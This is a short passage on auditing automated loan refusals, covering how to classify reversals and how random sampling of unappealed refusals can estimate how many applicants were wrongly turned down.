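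Every reversal should also lead to a search for similar cases. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues) discusses this kind of feedback loop for platforms. A lender could have reviewers record whether they reversed a decision because of a wrong fact, a misread transaction, a circumstance the model didn't cover or leniency. Leniency needs no further action, but the other causes may have affected other people. In Australia, such a duty would have required the department in 2017 either to re-examine every debt it had calculated by averaging income, or to appeal against the ruling and get a public decision.

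Even then, the lender would learn only about mistakes like those someone had appealed. To find the others, it has to review a random sample of the refusals nobody appealed. Suppose it refuses 10,000 people a year and 500 appeal. It re-examines 400 of the other 9,500 cases and finds that 20 were wrong. That is 5%, give or take about two points, so between 270 and 680 people probably had a good case but never appealed. The lender can write to the 20 and offer them the loan. To find the rest, it has to work out what the 20 have in common.
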